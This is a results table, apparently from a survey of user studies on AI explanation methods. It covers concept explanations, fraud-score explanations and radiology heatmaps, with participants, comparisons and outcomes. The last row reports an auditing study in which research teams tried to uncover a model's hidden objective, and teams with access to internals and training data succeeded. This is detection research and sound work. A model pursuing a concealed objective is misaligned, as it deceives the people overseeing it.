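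| Sixt and colleagues | 130 crowd workers | Concepts against sorted images | Attributes judged correctly | 32.2% against 80.8% |
| *CRAFT* | Online participants | CRAFT concepts against no explanation | Predicting a biased classifier | 94% against 62% |
| Geng and colleagues | Crowd workers | CRAFT concepts against no explanation | Predicting a biased classifier | 61% against 68% |
| Geng and colleagues | Crowd workers | VisionLogic concepts against no explanation | Predicting a biased classifier | 85% against 68% |
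| Jesus and colleagues | Three fraud analysts | Score with explanations against score alone | Accuracy | 57–60% against 51%, not significant |
| Amarasinghe and colleagues | The same three analysts | Score with explanations against score alone | Lost revenue, speed and confidence | No less revenue lost, slower decisions, higher confidence |
| Cohen and colleagues | Two radiologists | Latent Shift against standard heatmaps | Confidence from 1 to 5 | +0.15 for correct findings; +0.04 for false ones, not significant |
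| Antwarg and colleagues | Four warranty experts | None | Opinions in interviews | Satisfied; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Gnoss and colleagues | Nine auditors | None | Ratings from 1 to 7 | New ideas, but a poor match with experience; effect on accuracy unknown |
| Marks and colleagues | Four teams of researchers | Access to internals and training data against questioning alone | Finding the hidden objective | Three of three teams against none of one; effect of SAE features unknown |
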